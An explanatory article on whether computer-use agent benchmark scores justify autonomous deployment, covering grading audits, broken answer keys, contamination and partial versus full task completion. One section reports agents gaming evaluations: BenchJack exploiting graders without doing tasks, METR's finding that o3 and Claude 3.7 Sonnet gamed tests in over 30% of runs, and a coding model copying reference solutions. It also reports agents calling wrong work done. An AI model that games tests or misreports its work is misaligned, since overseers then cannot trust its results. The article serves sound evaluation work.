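# How to judge whether agent benchmark scores indicate readiness for autonomous deployment

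## What agent benchmarks report and what deployment requires

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and picks the next command. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, and carries out the actions it picks. A computer-use agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard, so in principle it can operate any program that an office worker can.

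Developers test such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and publish one percentage for each agent, called its headline score. On some well-known benchmarks, the best agents now score higher than the people who took the same test. Organisations use these scores when deciding whether an agent can work unattended. How useful a score is for that decision depends on how the benchmark produces it and on what unattended work requires.

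### One task, from start to verdict

In April 2024, Xie, Zhang and colleagues released *OSWorld*, a benchmark of 369 tasks for computer-use agents. They collected some of the tasks from forums, tutorials and how-to sites, and brainstormed others themselves. The tasks run on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, with everyday programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP.

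In one OSWorld task, a user asks for help removing all the "tracking things" that Amazon might have saved on the computer. Before the agent starts, OSWorld restores a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) from a snapshot, so every agent begins with the same files and open windows. The agent receives the request and a screenshot of the desktop. It replies with a line of code that controls the mouse or keyboard, for example by clicking 300 pixels across and 540 down. The virtual machine runs the code and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats.

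To succeed, an agent must work out that "tracking things" means cookies, find where Chrome lists them, delete Amazon's, and issue the action DONE to end the run. It can also issue FAIL if it judges a task impossible, which is the right answer for the 30 of 369 tasks that ask for something the software cannot do. A run also ends when the agent reaches the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15.

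A grader, which can be a script, a model or a person, then determines whether the agent completed the task. OSWorld uses scripts, with 134 different checking functions across the benchmark. For the Amazon task, the script fetches the cookie data from the virtual machine and checks whether Amazon's cookies are gone. The agent scores 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, though a few tasks allow fractional scores.

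The script checks only the end state, not how the agent reached it. An agent that erased every cookie in the browser would leave no Amazon cookies behind, so it could pass a check like this one even though it had logged the user out of every site. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that their checks do little to catch needless damage and that they had found no efficient way to detect side effects.

The headline score is the average of these results, written as a percentage. With 369 tasks, each one moves the score by about 0.27 percentage points. Entrants may leave out eight tasks that need Google Drive, under the rules on the project's website, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, so some scores are based on 361 tasks. Every failure counts as zero, whether the agent puts a heading in the wrong place or deletes a folder.

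Xie and colleagues used the same procedure to set the human baseline, having computer science students attempt every task. The students had basic computer skills but had not used the programs before, and they completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%). Their median time was just under two minutes, and their success rate fell to about 50% on tasks that took longer than three minutes. A score above the human baseline therefore means that an agent did better than capable newcomers to the software. Experienced clerks would presumably have scored higher than the students.

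### From 12% to 86%

The best model at launch, OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 12.24% using the accessibility tree, a text description of the items on the screen made for tools such as screen readers. The best model working from screenshots alone scored 5.80%. In a sample of 550 failures by the vision version of GPT-4, more than three quarters involved clicks in the wrong place.

In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, released a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified. The lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about two months of work by roughly ten people on some 300 reported problems. Websites had changed, instructions were ambiguous, and graders had rejected valid solutions. The team mostly changed the graders rather than the tasks, to keep old and new scores as comparable as it could. The best system at the time scored 60.76%.

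XLANG Lab reused the human score of about 72% from the original study instead of testing people again, so later comparisons are between agents on repaired tasks and students on unrepaired ones. If faulty graders lowered the students' scores in 2024, the true human score on today's version is higher.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results as of 7 August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0%, failing about fifty tasks. The top entry, a system from Intelligence Indeed that can both click and write code, scored 90.2%.

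| Entry on the official board | Date | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, one rollout per task | October 2025 | 62.6% | 10 |
| Agent S3 with GPT-5, best of ten rollouts | October 2025 | 69.9% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% | 1 |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 80.4% | 2 |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | May 2026 | 81.5% | 1 |
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | July 2026 | 90.2% | 1 |
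| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% | 1 |

As the last column shows, both leading scores come from a single run through the tasks. The leaderboard lists their standard deviation as 0.0, but a single run can't show how much scores vary. Where teams repeated the whole test, the standard deviation was 1.5 points over ten runs of Agent S3 and 2.2 points over two runs of Holo3. A gap of one or two points between single-run entries is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, with a self-reported score of 86.1% according to the tracker Steel.dev, is effectively level with Fable 5.

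The scores also depend on the scaffold around the model and the number of steps it is allowed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% on its own and 81.5% in a scaffold from a company named Pointer, which also let it run code. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, scored 42.9% when allowed 15 steps and 62.9% when allowed 100. An organisation that builds its own scaffold cannot assume its system will match these scores.

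For the newest models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* list no OSWorld-Verified score and instead report results on versions of OSWorld 2, a separate benchmark. Epoch AI reports that OSWorld 2 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Both companies quote the partial score, the average share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met, so the 89.3% for Fable 5.2 is not directly comparable with the 86.0% for Fable 5.

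### Ready for what, and under whose eye

Whether an agent is ready for deployment depends on five things: the agent, the work, the reliability target, the oversight policy and the cost. The agent includes its scaffold. The reliability target is the success rate and the limit on harm that the work requires. The oversight policy determines which cases a person reviews, approves or takes over. The cost includes the price of running the agent, the time of the people who supervise it and the damage from its mistakes. A change in any of the five can change whether the agent is ready, even if its benchmark score stays the same.

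The oversight policy makes the largest difference. In assistance, a person checks the agent's output before it takes effect, while in automation, or autonomous deployment, it takes effect without a person checking each case. Suppose an agent copies figures from invoices into a payment system and gets a share p of them right. Entering an invoice by hand costs h in labour, and checking the agent's entry costs r.

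When the agent assists a person, the person checks every invoice and redoes the failures. The average cost per invoice is r + (1 − p)h, where r is the cost of checking an entry, h is the cost of making one by hand, and p is the agent's success rate. This is cheaper than doing all the work by hand whenever r < p × h. If p is 0.86, the agent saves money as long as checking an entry costs less than 86% of making one. Even an agent that fails half the time can save money if its mistakes are quick to spot.

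With automation, nobody checks the agent's work, so each failure does damage c. The organisation saves h on every invoice and loses (1 − p)c on average, so it gains only if c < h / (1 − p). At a success rate of p = 0.86, the limit is about seven times h. If an invoice takes two minutes to enter, automation loses money when the average mistake costs more than about fourteen minutes' labour, and a payment to the wrong supplier will usually cost more than that. At a 99% success rate, the limit rises to 200 minutes' labour.

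These calculations show that the same 86% score can be high enough for assistance but far too low for automation. They leave out the cost of running the agent, and the first assumes that the reviewer catches every error. They also use only averages, so a reliability target needs a separate limit on harm, because one ruinous payment can outweigh years of saved time.

Real products often sit between the two. OpenAI tells users of GPT-6 Astra that they can delegate tasks "with greater confidence" in its judgment. According to the same announcement, safety checks may pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, the company's coding product, and ask the user to review an action before it goes ahead. A benchmark run without this oversight policy measures a different arrangement from the one users have.

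### The premises between a score and a decision

Someone who sees a high score and concludes that the agent can do a job unattended is relying on an argument with several premises, usually unstated:

1. The verdicts are correct: the runs that the grader passed really did what the user asked, and the runs it failed did not.
2. The tasks resemble the work.
3. The average predicts the next run.
4. The attempts allowed in the test match the attempts allowed in use.
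5. The agent's errors get repaired before they do harm.
6. The failures that remain are visible and affordable.

An inaccurate benchmark score may understate an agent's ability. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) found that 15.3% of 150 "fail" verdicts were wrong. A lenient grader has the opposite effect, so both the size and the direction of grading errors matter.

How closely a benchmark resembles deployment depends on the size of its tasks as much as their subject. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed OSWorld task by task, judged the tasks realistic but small, usually part of a larger activity. The median task needs six actions. One example of a small task is filling the background of an image with green.

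An average can also hide how well an agent does the work a particular buyer needs. In the 2024 results, GPT-4 scored 12.24% overall, but 26.53% on tasks in the code editor and the image editor and only 3.58% on office software, while the students scored between 70% and 75% in every category. For a firm that wanted help with spreadsheets, the 3.58% was the relevant score. Even a high average can hide such differences. An agent could average 86% by always succeeding on 86% of tasks and always failing on the rest, or by having an 86% chance of success on every task. The organisation could learn which tasks to keep away from the first agent, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

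Agent S3 with GPT-5 gained about seven points by making ten attempts at each task and choosing one. The first entry on the official leaderboard to pass the human score, at 72.6% in December 2025, used the same method. In a virtual machine, the nine unused attempts use only computing time, because restoring the snapshot undoes their effects. A deployed agent can't undo an email it has sent to a customer, so it can't run that task ten times and keep only the best attempt.

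Grading only the end state reveals little about how agents correct their mistakes, because a clean run and one with many corrected mistakes get the same score. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate subgoals, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Recovery matters more in deployment, where a mistake can take effect before the agent corrects it.

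The last premise concerns silent failure, in which someone accepts a wrong result as correct. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the top agents scored 98% on 52 tasks in the browser versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents lost most of the other points by misreading the page, and they usually still reported the work as done. For a company's accounts, silent errors in 2% of runs may be worse than 10% of runs stopping with a warning, because a person can finish the stopped runs.

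The oversight policy determines how much a decision depends on each premise. Carefully reviewing every case can make up for a bad grader or an unlucky run, but it takes the reviewer's time. Without that review, a single false premise can invalidate the argument.

### The case for trusting scores

The alternatives to a benchmark are often worse. A demonstration shows only tasks the vendor chose, and a customer's praise includes no count of failures. OSWorld gives every agent the same requests from the same starting snapshots. To appear on the verified board, a team must let XLANG Lab run its agent or, if the lab trusts its institution, share its monitoring data and records of the runs. In at least one prominent case, an independent result was also close to the developer's own. R&D World (2026) lists 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic's own testing, one point away from the official figure.

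Comparisons over several years are less reliable. Epoch AI notes that XLANG Lab kept editing the tasks after the 2025 repair and had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time of the review, so part of the rise may come from an easier test. But the climb from 12% to 86% is too large for better instructions to explain. When the best scores were near 70%, Epoch AI attributed much of the progress to real improvement in using computers.

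The best argument that agent benchmark scores are meaningful is that they have risen along with results on tests much closer to paid work. Anthropic reports that the OSWorld 2.1 score rose from 83.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 89.3% for Fable 5.2. Between the same two models, scores rose from 31.4% to 51.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, and from 17.9% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. OpenAI's scores also rose on both kinds of test between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, from 65.7% to 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench.

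The link is weaker between models from different companies. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra has the lowest OSWorld 2.1 score of the five models, 79.5%, yet it beats Fable 5.1 on the freelance projects. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes fourth on OSWorld 2.1 and first on AutomationBench. A single model's scores can also differ widely. Fable 5.2 meets 89.3% of the checkpoints on one test but meets a professional's standard on only 41.3% of the freelance projects. A buyer who used the higher figure to forecast freelance work would have expected more than twice the model's actual success rate.

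## Whether the pass and fail verdicts are correct

A headline score counts a grader's verdicts, and a grader can err in both directions. False fails, where the grader rejects a correct result, lower the score. So do broken tasks, which no agent could complete because the instructions, the test machine or a website the task depends on is faulty. False passes, where the grader accepts a wrong result, raise the score, as do exploits, where an agent gets a pass by manipulating the grading instead of doing the task. Contamination means the agent had access to the answer, through its training data or a web search during the test. The verdict may then be accurate, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new task.

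### An audit of 150 failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong et al., July 2026) re-examines 150 public records of runs that graders had marked as failures. Of these, 57 came from OSWorld-Verified and 93 from four web benchmarks. Among the web benchmarks, WebArena and VisualWebArena test the use of ordinary websites, WorkArena covers administrative work in the business program ServiceNow, and AssistantBench consists of questions that an agent must answer from the live web. Each record contained the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

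Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, independently sorted every run into genuine failure, false fail, broken task or unclear, and gave a cause for each genuine failure. Two groups of people then labelled 104 runs without seeing the models' answers. These were the 74 runs where the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 where they had agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label was final. If they disagreed, a majority vote decided the label. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given.

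Of the 150 fail verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). The grader had rejected a correct result in 16 runs (10.7%), and the task was broken in 7 (4.7%). Another 5 runs were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Wrong fail verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
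| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

The errors follow from how each benchmark grades. WebArena often compares the agent's answer with a fixed text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. AssistantBench depends on the live web, where one agent looking for a place to eat got a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena's graders check specific records and fields in ServiceNow, so a correct answer is less likely to take an unexpected form. But the samples are too small to rank the benchmarks, since even 0 errors in 24 runs is compatible with a true error rate above 10%.

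The labels also depend partly on judgement. The two groups of people agreed on 85.6% of the 104 verdicts. On the same runs, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the fail verdicts to be wrong, and one of the human groups judged 20.2% to be wrong. Those runs included every run the models had disagreed about, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary runs. Still, the 15.3% is best read as between 10% and 20%.

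With screenshots, one model found 14 false fails, compared with 8 without them, and the other found 10, compared with 6. A buyer who wants to check a vendor's test results should therefore ask for the screenshots as well as the text logs.

### When the answer key is wrong

The audit covered individual runs, but faults in the tasks themselves can do more damage because they affect every agent tested. The best-documented case is τ-bench, which tests customer service agents. The agent talks to a simulated customer and uses software tools to look up and change bookings or orders, and the grader checks the result against an answer key.

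*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the benchmark's airline and retail tasks. In one airline task, the answer key required giving a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's policy allowed this only after the customer had changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy. In another task, the key accepted only a booking with no checked bags, though a booking with three free bags was equally valid.

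Other tasks were too vague to have a single right answer. A customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" when the account held two, and the grader would accept only one. Cuadron and colleagues judged that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail.

Three models each attempted the original and corrected tasks three times. On the airline tasks, GPT-5's average score rose from 45.3% to 78.9%, Claude Sonnet 4's from 51.3% to 72.1%, and that of the open-weight model Qwen3-Thinking from 49.3% to 58.5%. GPT-5 went from last to first, so a buyer who relied on the original scores would have picked the wrong model. Some of the increase comes from clearer instructions, which make a task easier, rather than from corrected grading errors.

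*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) dropped the faulty airline tasks instead of repairing them. It counted 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty, citing the review by Cuadron and colleagues, and used the remaining 26. The paper's public dashboard shows results for 13 agents on each set. The highest score was 58.8% on *τ-bench (airline, original)* and 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Some of this gap may be because the dropped tasks were also harder.

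The 26 clean tasks make up 52% of the full set, so to score 58.8% the agent must have passed some of the tasks with known errors. On those tasks, it may have found a correct solution that the answer key happened to allow, or made the same mistake as the key.

Removing the faulty tasks also brought the agents' confidence much closer to their success rates. Rabanser and colleagues had asked each agent how confident it was in its result, and an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Consistency between runs of the same task did not reliably improve, so bad grading does not explain why agents succeed on one run and fail on the next.

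### Passes that the agent did not earn

Dong and colleagues sampled only runs that had scored zero, so their audit could find runs that were wrongly failed but not runs that were wrongly passed. Correcting a score with this audit alone can therefore only raise it. Finding false passes requires sampling passed runs and checking whether the agent really did the work.

The few such checks have produced conflicting results. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) had people re-grade two agents' runs on OSWorld-Verified and found many false fails but no false passes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an expert's review of 30 web runs that human annotators had labelled as successes. The expert rejected 8 of them (27%). In one of the rejected runs, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one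 that showed a mobile screenshot.

The 27% measures human labellers' errors on web tasks, so it doesn't necessarily apply to OSWorld's scripts. It also comes from only 30 runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 44%. Still, the labellers' errors show that a person looking for mistakes can miss a plausible wrong result.

An agent can also pass some tasks without attempting them. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a review of benchmark flaws, lists τ-bench tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing. On OSWorld, an agent that issued FAIL on every task would pass the 30 impossible ones and score 8.1%, which is higher than the 5.80% scored by the best screenshot-only model at the benchmark's launch.

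Exploits could raise a score much further. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor called BenchJack to look for them. Each exploit had to work in an official run and use only information and actions available to the agent being tested. BenchJack obtained near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, including OSWorld, WebArena and the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, without completing a single task.

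In many cases the benchmark had not properly separated the agent from the grader, so the agent could influence the evidence used to grade it. XLANG Lab runs some agents itself before listing their scores. This makes it harder for a developer to tamper with the test, but does not by itself prevent an agent from finding an exploit during an official run.

This finding shows that an agent could cheat, but it isn't evidence that the systems on the leaderboards did. Agents do sometimes game tests without being told to, however. Wang and colleagues cite the research organisation METR, which saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet do so in more than 30% of evaluation runs. A buyer can't tell from a headline score how many passes an agent got by gaming the test.

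Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. A first round of patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones when it searched again. Three rounds reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10% on four benchmarks with sounder designs, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. SWE-bench Verified and the command-line test Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after the first round, and the team concluded that benchmarks with such risky designs need rebuilding. The researchers made all these patches themselves, so a published score is protected only if the benchmark's maintainers had adopted them, or equivalent ones, before the agent took the test.

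### Answers known in advance

Contamination can enter through the scaffold as well as the model. In December 2025, the Princeton leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* removed all results for one scaffold because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

An agent may also find the answers while it works. IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang and colleagues, it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from reference solutions that the benchmark had left accessible. Had it failed those tasks instead, its score would have been about 61%.

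Looking up a solution during a test can be legitimate. Xie and colleagues took many OSWorld tasks from public forums and tutorials, so the solutions were online before the benchmark existed. A person asked to change an unfamiliar setting would search for the same pages, and a deployed agent can too. The score is misleading if a buyer applies it to work with no public instructions, such as a company's own approval procedure. Dong and colleagues recommend that each benchmark state what an agent may look up, and that tests on self-contained websites block access to the rest of the internet.

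### Correcting a score of 80%

The audit's rates allow a rough correction. Suppose an agent passes 1,200 of 1,500 tasks, a score of 80%. Of its 300 fails, 10.7% (32) would be correct results that the grader rejected, and 4.7% (14) would be broken tasks. Counting the 32 false fails as passes gives 1,232 passes. The 14 broken tasks don't measure the agent's ability, so excluding them leaves 1,486 tasks. The corrected score is 1,232 / 1,486, or 82.9%.

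Sampling error in the audit makes little difference to the corrected score, which is 81.7% with both rates at the low ends of their 95% confidence intervals and 84.9% with both at the high ends.

False passes matter more. The general formula is

corrected score = (s(1 − f) + (1 − s)a) / (1 − (1 − s)b)

where s is the published score, f is the share of passes that are false, a is the share of fails that are really correct results, and b is the share of fails caused by broken tasks. The audit supplies a and b but not f, so f has to be an assumption.

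| Assumed share of passes that are false | False passes among 1,200 | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 82.9% |
| 3.6% | 43 | 80.0% |
| 5% | 60 | 78.9% |
| 10% | 120 | 74.8% |
| 27% | 320 | 61.4% |

If just 3.6% of the passes are false, they cancel the whole upward correction. An agent that scores 80% has four times as many passes as fails, so a 1% error rate among passes affects four times as many runs as the same rate among fails. The last row uses the rate from the expert's review of 30 web runs and is closer to a worst case than to an estimate. The first row is the better guide for OSWorld, where Cui and colleagues found no false passes, provided the agent didn't exploit the grader.

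### How the correction changes as agents improve

The same rates would not apply to an agent that scored 40% or 95%. If an agent actually completes a share q of the tasks, and the grader rejects a share e of its correct results, then false fails make up eq of all tasks and genuine failures make up 1 − q. The share of fail verdicts that are wrong is therefore eq / (eq + 1 − q).

Suppose a grader fails 5% of correct solutions and makes no other errors. For an agent that correctly completes half the tasks, about 5% of the fail verdicts are wrong. That share rises to 17% for an agent that completes 80% of the tasks, and to 49% for one that completes 95%. If an agent completed every task, all its fail verdicts would be wrong. Broken tasks have a similar effect because they make up a larger share of the failures as agents complete more of the other tasks. Near the top of a leaderboard, a gap between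 two agents may therefore depend largely on whose correct solutions the grader happened to accept.

The re-grading by Cui and colleagues shows that fail verdicts can be wrong more often for a stronger agent. The scripts gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 55.9% and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker agent, a score of 22.4%. The published accuracy figures imply that human graders would have given them about 66% and 30%. On those numbers, about 22% of Claude's fail verdicts were wrong, compared with about 10% of UI-TARS's. The gap would have been larger if the scripts had rejected the same share of each agent's correct results, but they rejected roughly 15% of Claude's and 25% of UI-TARS's.

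There are other reasons to doubt that the audit's rates hold for today's best agents. A more capable agent may solve a task in a way that the script's author did not foresee, which would produce more false fails. It may also be better at finding exploits, which would produce more false passes. Repairs to the benchmark should reduce both kinds of error, and XLANG Lab has kept editing OSWorld's tasks.

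For a single agent, reviewing its own runs is better than relying on an error rate from an audit of other runs. Claude Fable 5 failed about fifty tasks on OSWorld-Verified. At the audit's rate for that benchmark, about nine of those verdicts would be wrong, but the true number could be much higher. Fifty runs are few enough for people to review each one, along with a random sample of the passes.

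## From short test tasks to complete jobs

Even when every task is graded correctly, a benchmark score measures performance only on the benchmark's own tasks. OSWorld's tasks are short, but the jobs organisations want to hand over are usually longer, such as an expense claim or a month's bookkeeping. In 2026 the OSWorld team built a second benchmark from jobs closer to that size. In its first tests, the best agent completed about one fifth of the new benchmark, though it had completed more than four fifths of OSWorld.

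### What OSWorld 2.0 tests

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes 108 workflows released in June. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for a task in the original OSWorld. The agent still works in a virtual machine with ordinary desktop programs, and it can also use 31 websites that the researchers host, including email, a bank and a team chat. About 65% of the tasks require at least two programs or services.

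The request states the goal, but the agent often has to find the details in files, old messages and account records. In some tasks, a new email or chat message arrives partway through and changes what the agent should do. In others, the records are incomplete or contradict each other. The agent can then ask a simulated user, an AI model that answers only from a fixed set of facts about the task.

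One request, quoted by Steel.dev, is "Please help me submit a reimbursement claim in the ExpenseFlow system." ExpenseFlow is an old-fashioned web portal, and a guide to it is already open on the screen. The agent has to learn from the guide which account codes to use and which documents to upload. It finds receipts and e-tickets in the user's Gmail, checks them against travel charges in a bank account, and identifies the right amount on cluttered receipts. The portal also requires employee details missing from the request, so the agent has to look them up in an earlier expense report. While the agent works, a new email changes the claim, and it has to review what it has already entered. The evidence also contains an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent should ask before it submits.

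Claude Opus 4.7 completed much of this claim, but it lost track of the exact daily allowances and attachments before submitting it. A finance department would probably have sent the claim back.

The jobs are realistic, but they are not a sample of real jobs. Trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning each field from tutorials, manuals and practice with the software. They based the tasks on online discussions and their own experience. Interviews with professionals produced good tasks but cost too much to do at scale. The expense claim's most distinctive features are also rare. Only 10 of the 108 tasks change while the agent works, and only 6 test whether it asks the user for help. An agent that failed all of these could still complete at least 85% of the tasks.

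### Two ways to count the same work

OSWorld 2.0 grades the final state of the machine against a list of checkpoints, with an average of 27.25 per task. Scripts check most of them, and an AI model judges the rest, which carry 11.53% of the total score. The checkpoints are used to calculate two percentages. The partial score is the weighted share of checkpoints met on each task, averaged across tasks. Binary completion is the share of tasks on which the agent met every checkpoint.

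Suppose an agent attempts four tasks, each with 20 equally weighted checkpoints, and meets 20, 19, 18 and 11 of them. Its partial score is (20 + 19 + 18 + 11) / 80, or 85%. Its binary completion rate, which counts only tasks where it meets every checkpoint, is 1 / 4, or 25%.

A partial score on its own sets only an upper limit on binary completion. An agent with a partial score of 85% might have finished 85% of the tasks and never started the others, or it might have finished none and left a small fault in each. With both figures, a buyer can work out how close the unfinished tasks came:

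average credit on unfinished tasks = (P − B) / (1 − B)

where P is the partial score and B is binary completion. In the example, this gives (0.85 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 80%.

For autonomous deployment, binary completion is the relevant figure because nobody will be there to finish incomplete work. When a person finishes the agent's work, the partial score is more informative, but it still overstates the time saved. If the agent meets 18 of 20 checkpoints, the person doesn't know which two it missed and may have to check all 20.

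The two figures can be very far apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on 1,235 legal tasks from a benchmark by Harvey AI, in which the agent reads a set of documents and drafts what a law firm partner has asked for. An AI judge marked the drafts against criteria written by experts. Fable 5.1 met 90.81% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 19.09% of the tasks. The median task had 56 criteria, so the formula implies that a typical failed draft missed about six. Neither percentage shows whether those six were minor omissions or included the clause the client was worried about.

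### From 83.5% to 20.6%

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0, it did best of the seven models that Yuan and colleagues tested, but it completed 20.6% of the tasks, with a partial-credit score of 54.8%. The 20.6% is the figure to compare with 83.5%, because nearly all OSWorld-Verified tasks are graded pass or fail. On the tasks it didn't complete, Opus 4.8 earned about 43% of the credit on average, so many of them were far from finished.

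Task length accounts for part of the drop. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any of the longest tasks, where errors have the most chances to accumulate.

But length can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 scored 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified and did far worse even on the shorter tasks here. Among tasks that a skilled person can finish in under half an hour, Yuan and colleagues found that only 11.1% were easy for agents (an average partial score above 70%), while 44.4% were hard (an average below 30%). In one booking task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across the page. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent decides where to click from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks.

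These results don't show how a person would score under the same strict grading. Two annotators completed each task during quality checks, which shows only that the jobs are possible. A careful employee might also miss one checkpoint in 27 now and then, so 20.6% does not mean a fifth of human performance.

The runs were also expensive. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or roughly $350 per completed task, not including the cost of checking which tasks it had completed.

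### Higher scores on a changing test

By September 2026 the scores had roughly doubled. Anthropic reports a partial score of 77.9% and binary completion of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, averaged over five runs with a limit of 500 steps. The table below compares these scores with other results. The two rows marked "research partner" come from the leaderboard *OSWorld 2.0*, published by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark.

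| Model | Who ran the test | Tasks used | Partial score | Binary completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Benchmark's authors | June release | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark's authors | June release | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Developer | August release with further fixes | 72.9% | 36.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Developer | August release with further fixes | 75.4% | 39.6% |
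| Claude Fable 5.1 | Developer | August release with further fixes | 77.9% | 41.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, first entry | Research partner | Not stated | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, second entry | Research partner | Not stated | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Developer | August release, offline subset | 72.6% | Not given |

The models in this table were tested on more than one version of the benchmark. Anthropic used the August release with later repairs by the benchmark's developers, plus further fixes to the task set-up and grading scripts that it had reported to them. It used Claude Opus 4.8 for the checkpoints that need an AI grader, whereas the original study used Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the safeguards of Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 stopped a task, Anthropic scored that task as zero, which probably lowered those models' results. Anthropic warns against comparing these scores with results on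 earlier releases.

Scores for two models suggest how much the task revisions matter. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic had earlier published partial scores of 66.1% for Fable 5 and 70.6% for Opus 5. On the revised tasks, the models scored 72.9% and 75.4%. If the revisions account for these gains of five to seven points, they could also account for about a quarter of the 23-point difference between Opus 4.8 in June and Fable 5.1 in September. The newer scores may well be more accurate, since the repairs remove false failures, but comparing scores across releases would then exaggerate the progress.

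OpenAI's 72.6% comes from a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Google used the same subset for Gemini 4 Argon and, as Steel.dev notes, published the best of three runs (69.2%), whereas Anthropic averaged five. The step limit also affects some agents' scores. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, binary completion for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 4.6% with 150 steps to 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500, while GPT-5.5 stays at 13.0% at all three limits.

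The 13-point difference in binary completion between the two Snorkel AI entries for Opus 5 is harder to explain. Both used maximum effort and the same way of issuing actions, and the leaderboard includes no explanation. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are only two points apart. A buyer comparing figures from different vendors could easily mistake a difference in test conditions for a difference between models.

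### Which figure developers quote

Yuan and colleagues made binary completion their primary measure. Epoch AI also charts it, and Snorkel AI ranks by it. Developers tend to lead with the partial score, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 also gives binary completion, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't. According to Steel.dev, Meta, Alibaba and the agent company Simular have published both. Steel.dev ranks by partial score because that score separates the agents better.

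Astra's missing completion rate is hard to guess from its partial score of 72.6%. Three results with similar partial scores have quite different completion rates: 28.3% for Simular's agent, 33.3% for Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, and 36.1% for Fable 5. The two measures can also rank agents differently. Snorkel AI's top entry for Opus 5 at high effort completed more tasks than its top entry at the next setting up (36.9% against 33.3%) but had a lower partial score (68.9% against 73.1%).

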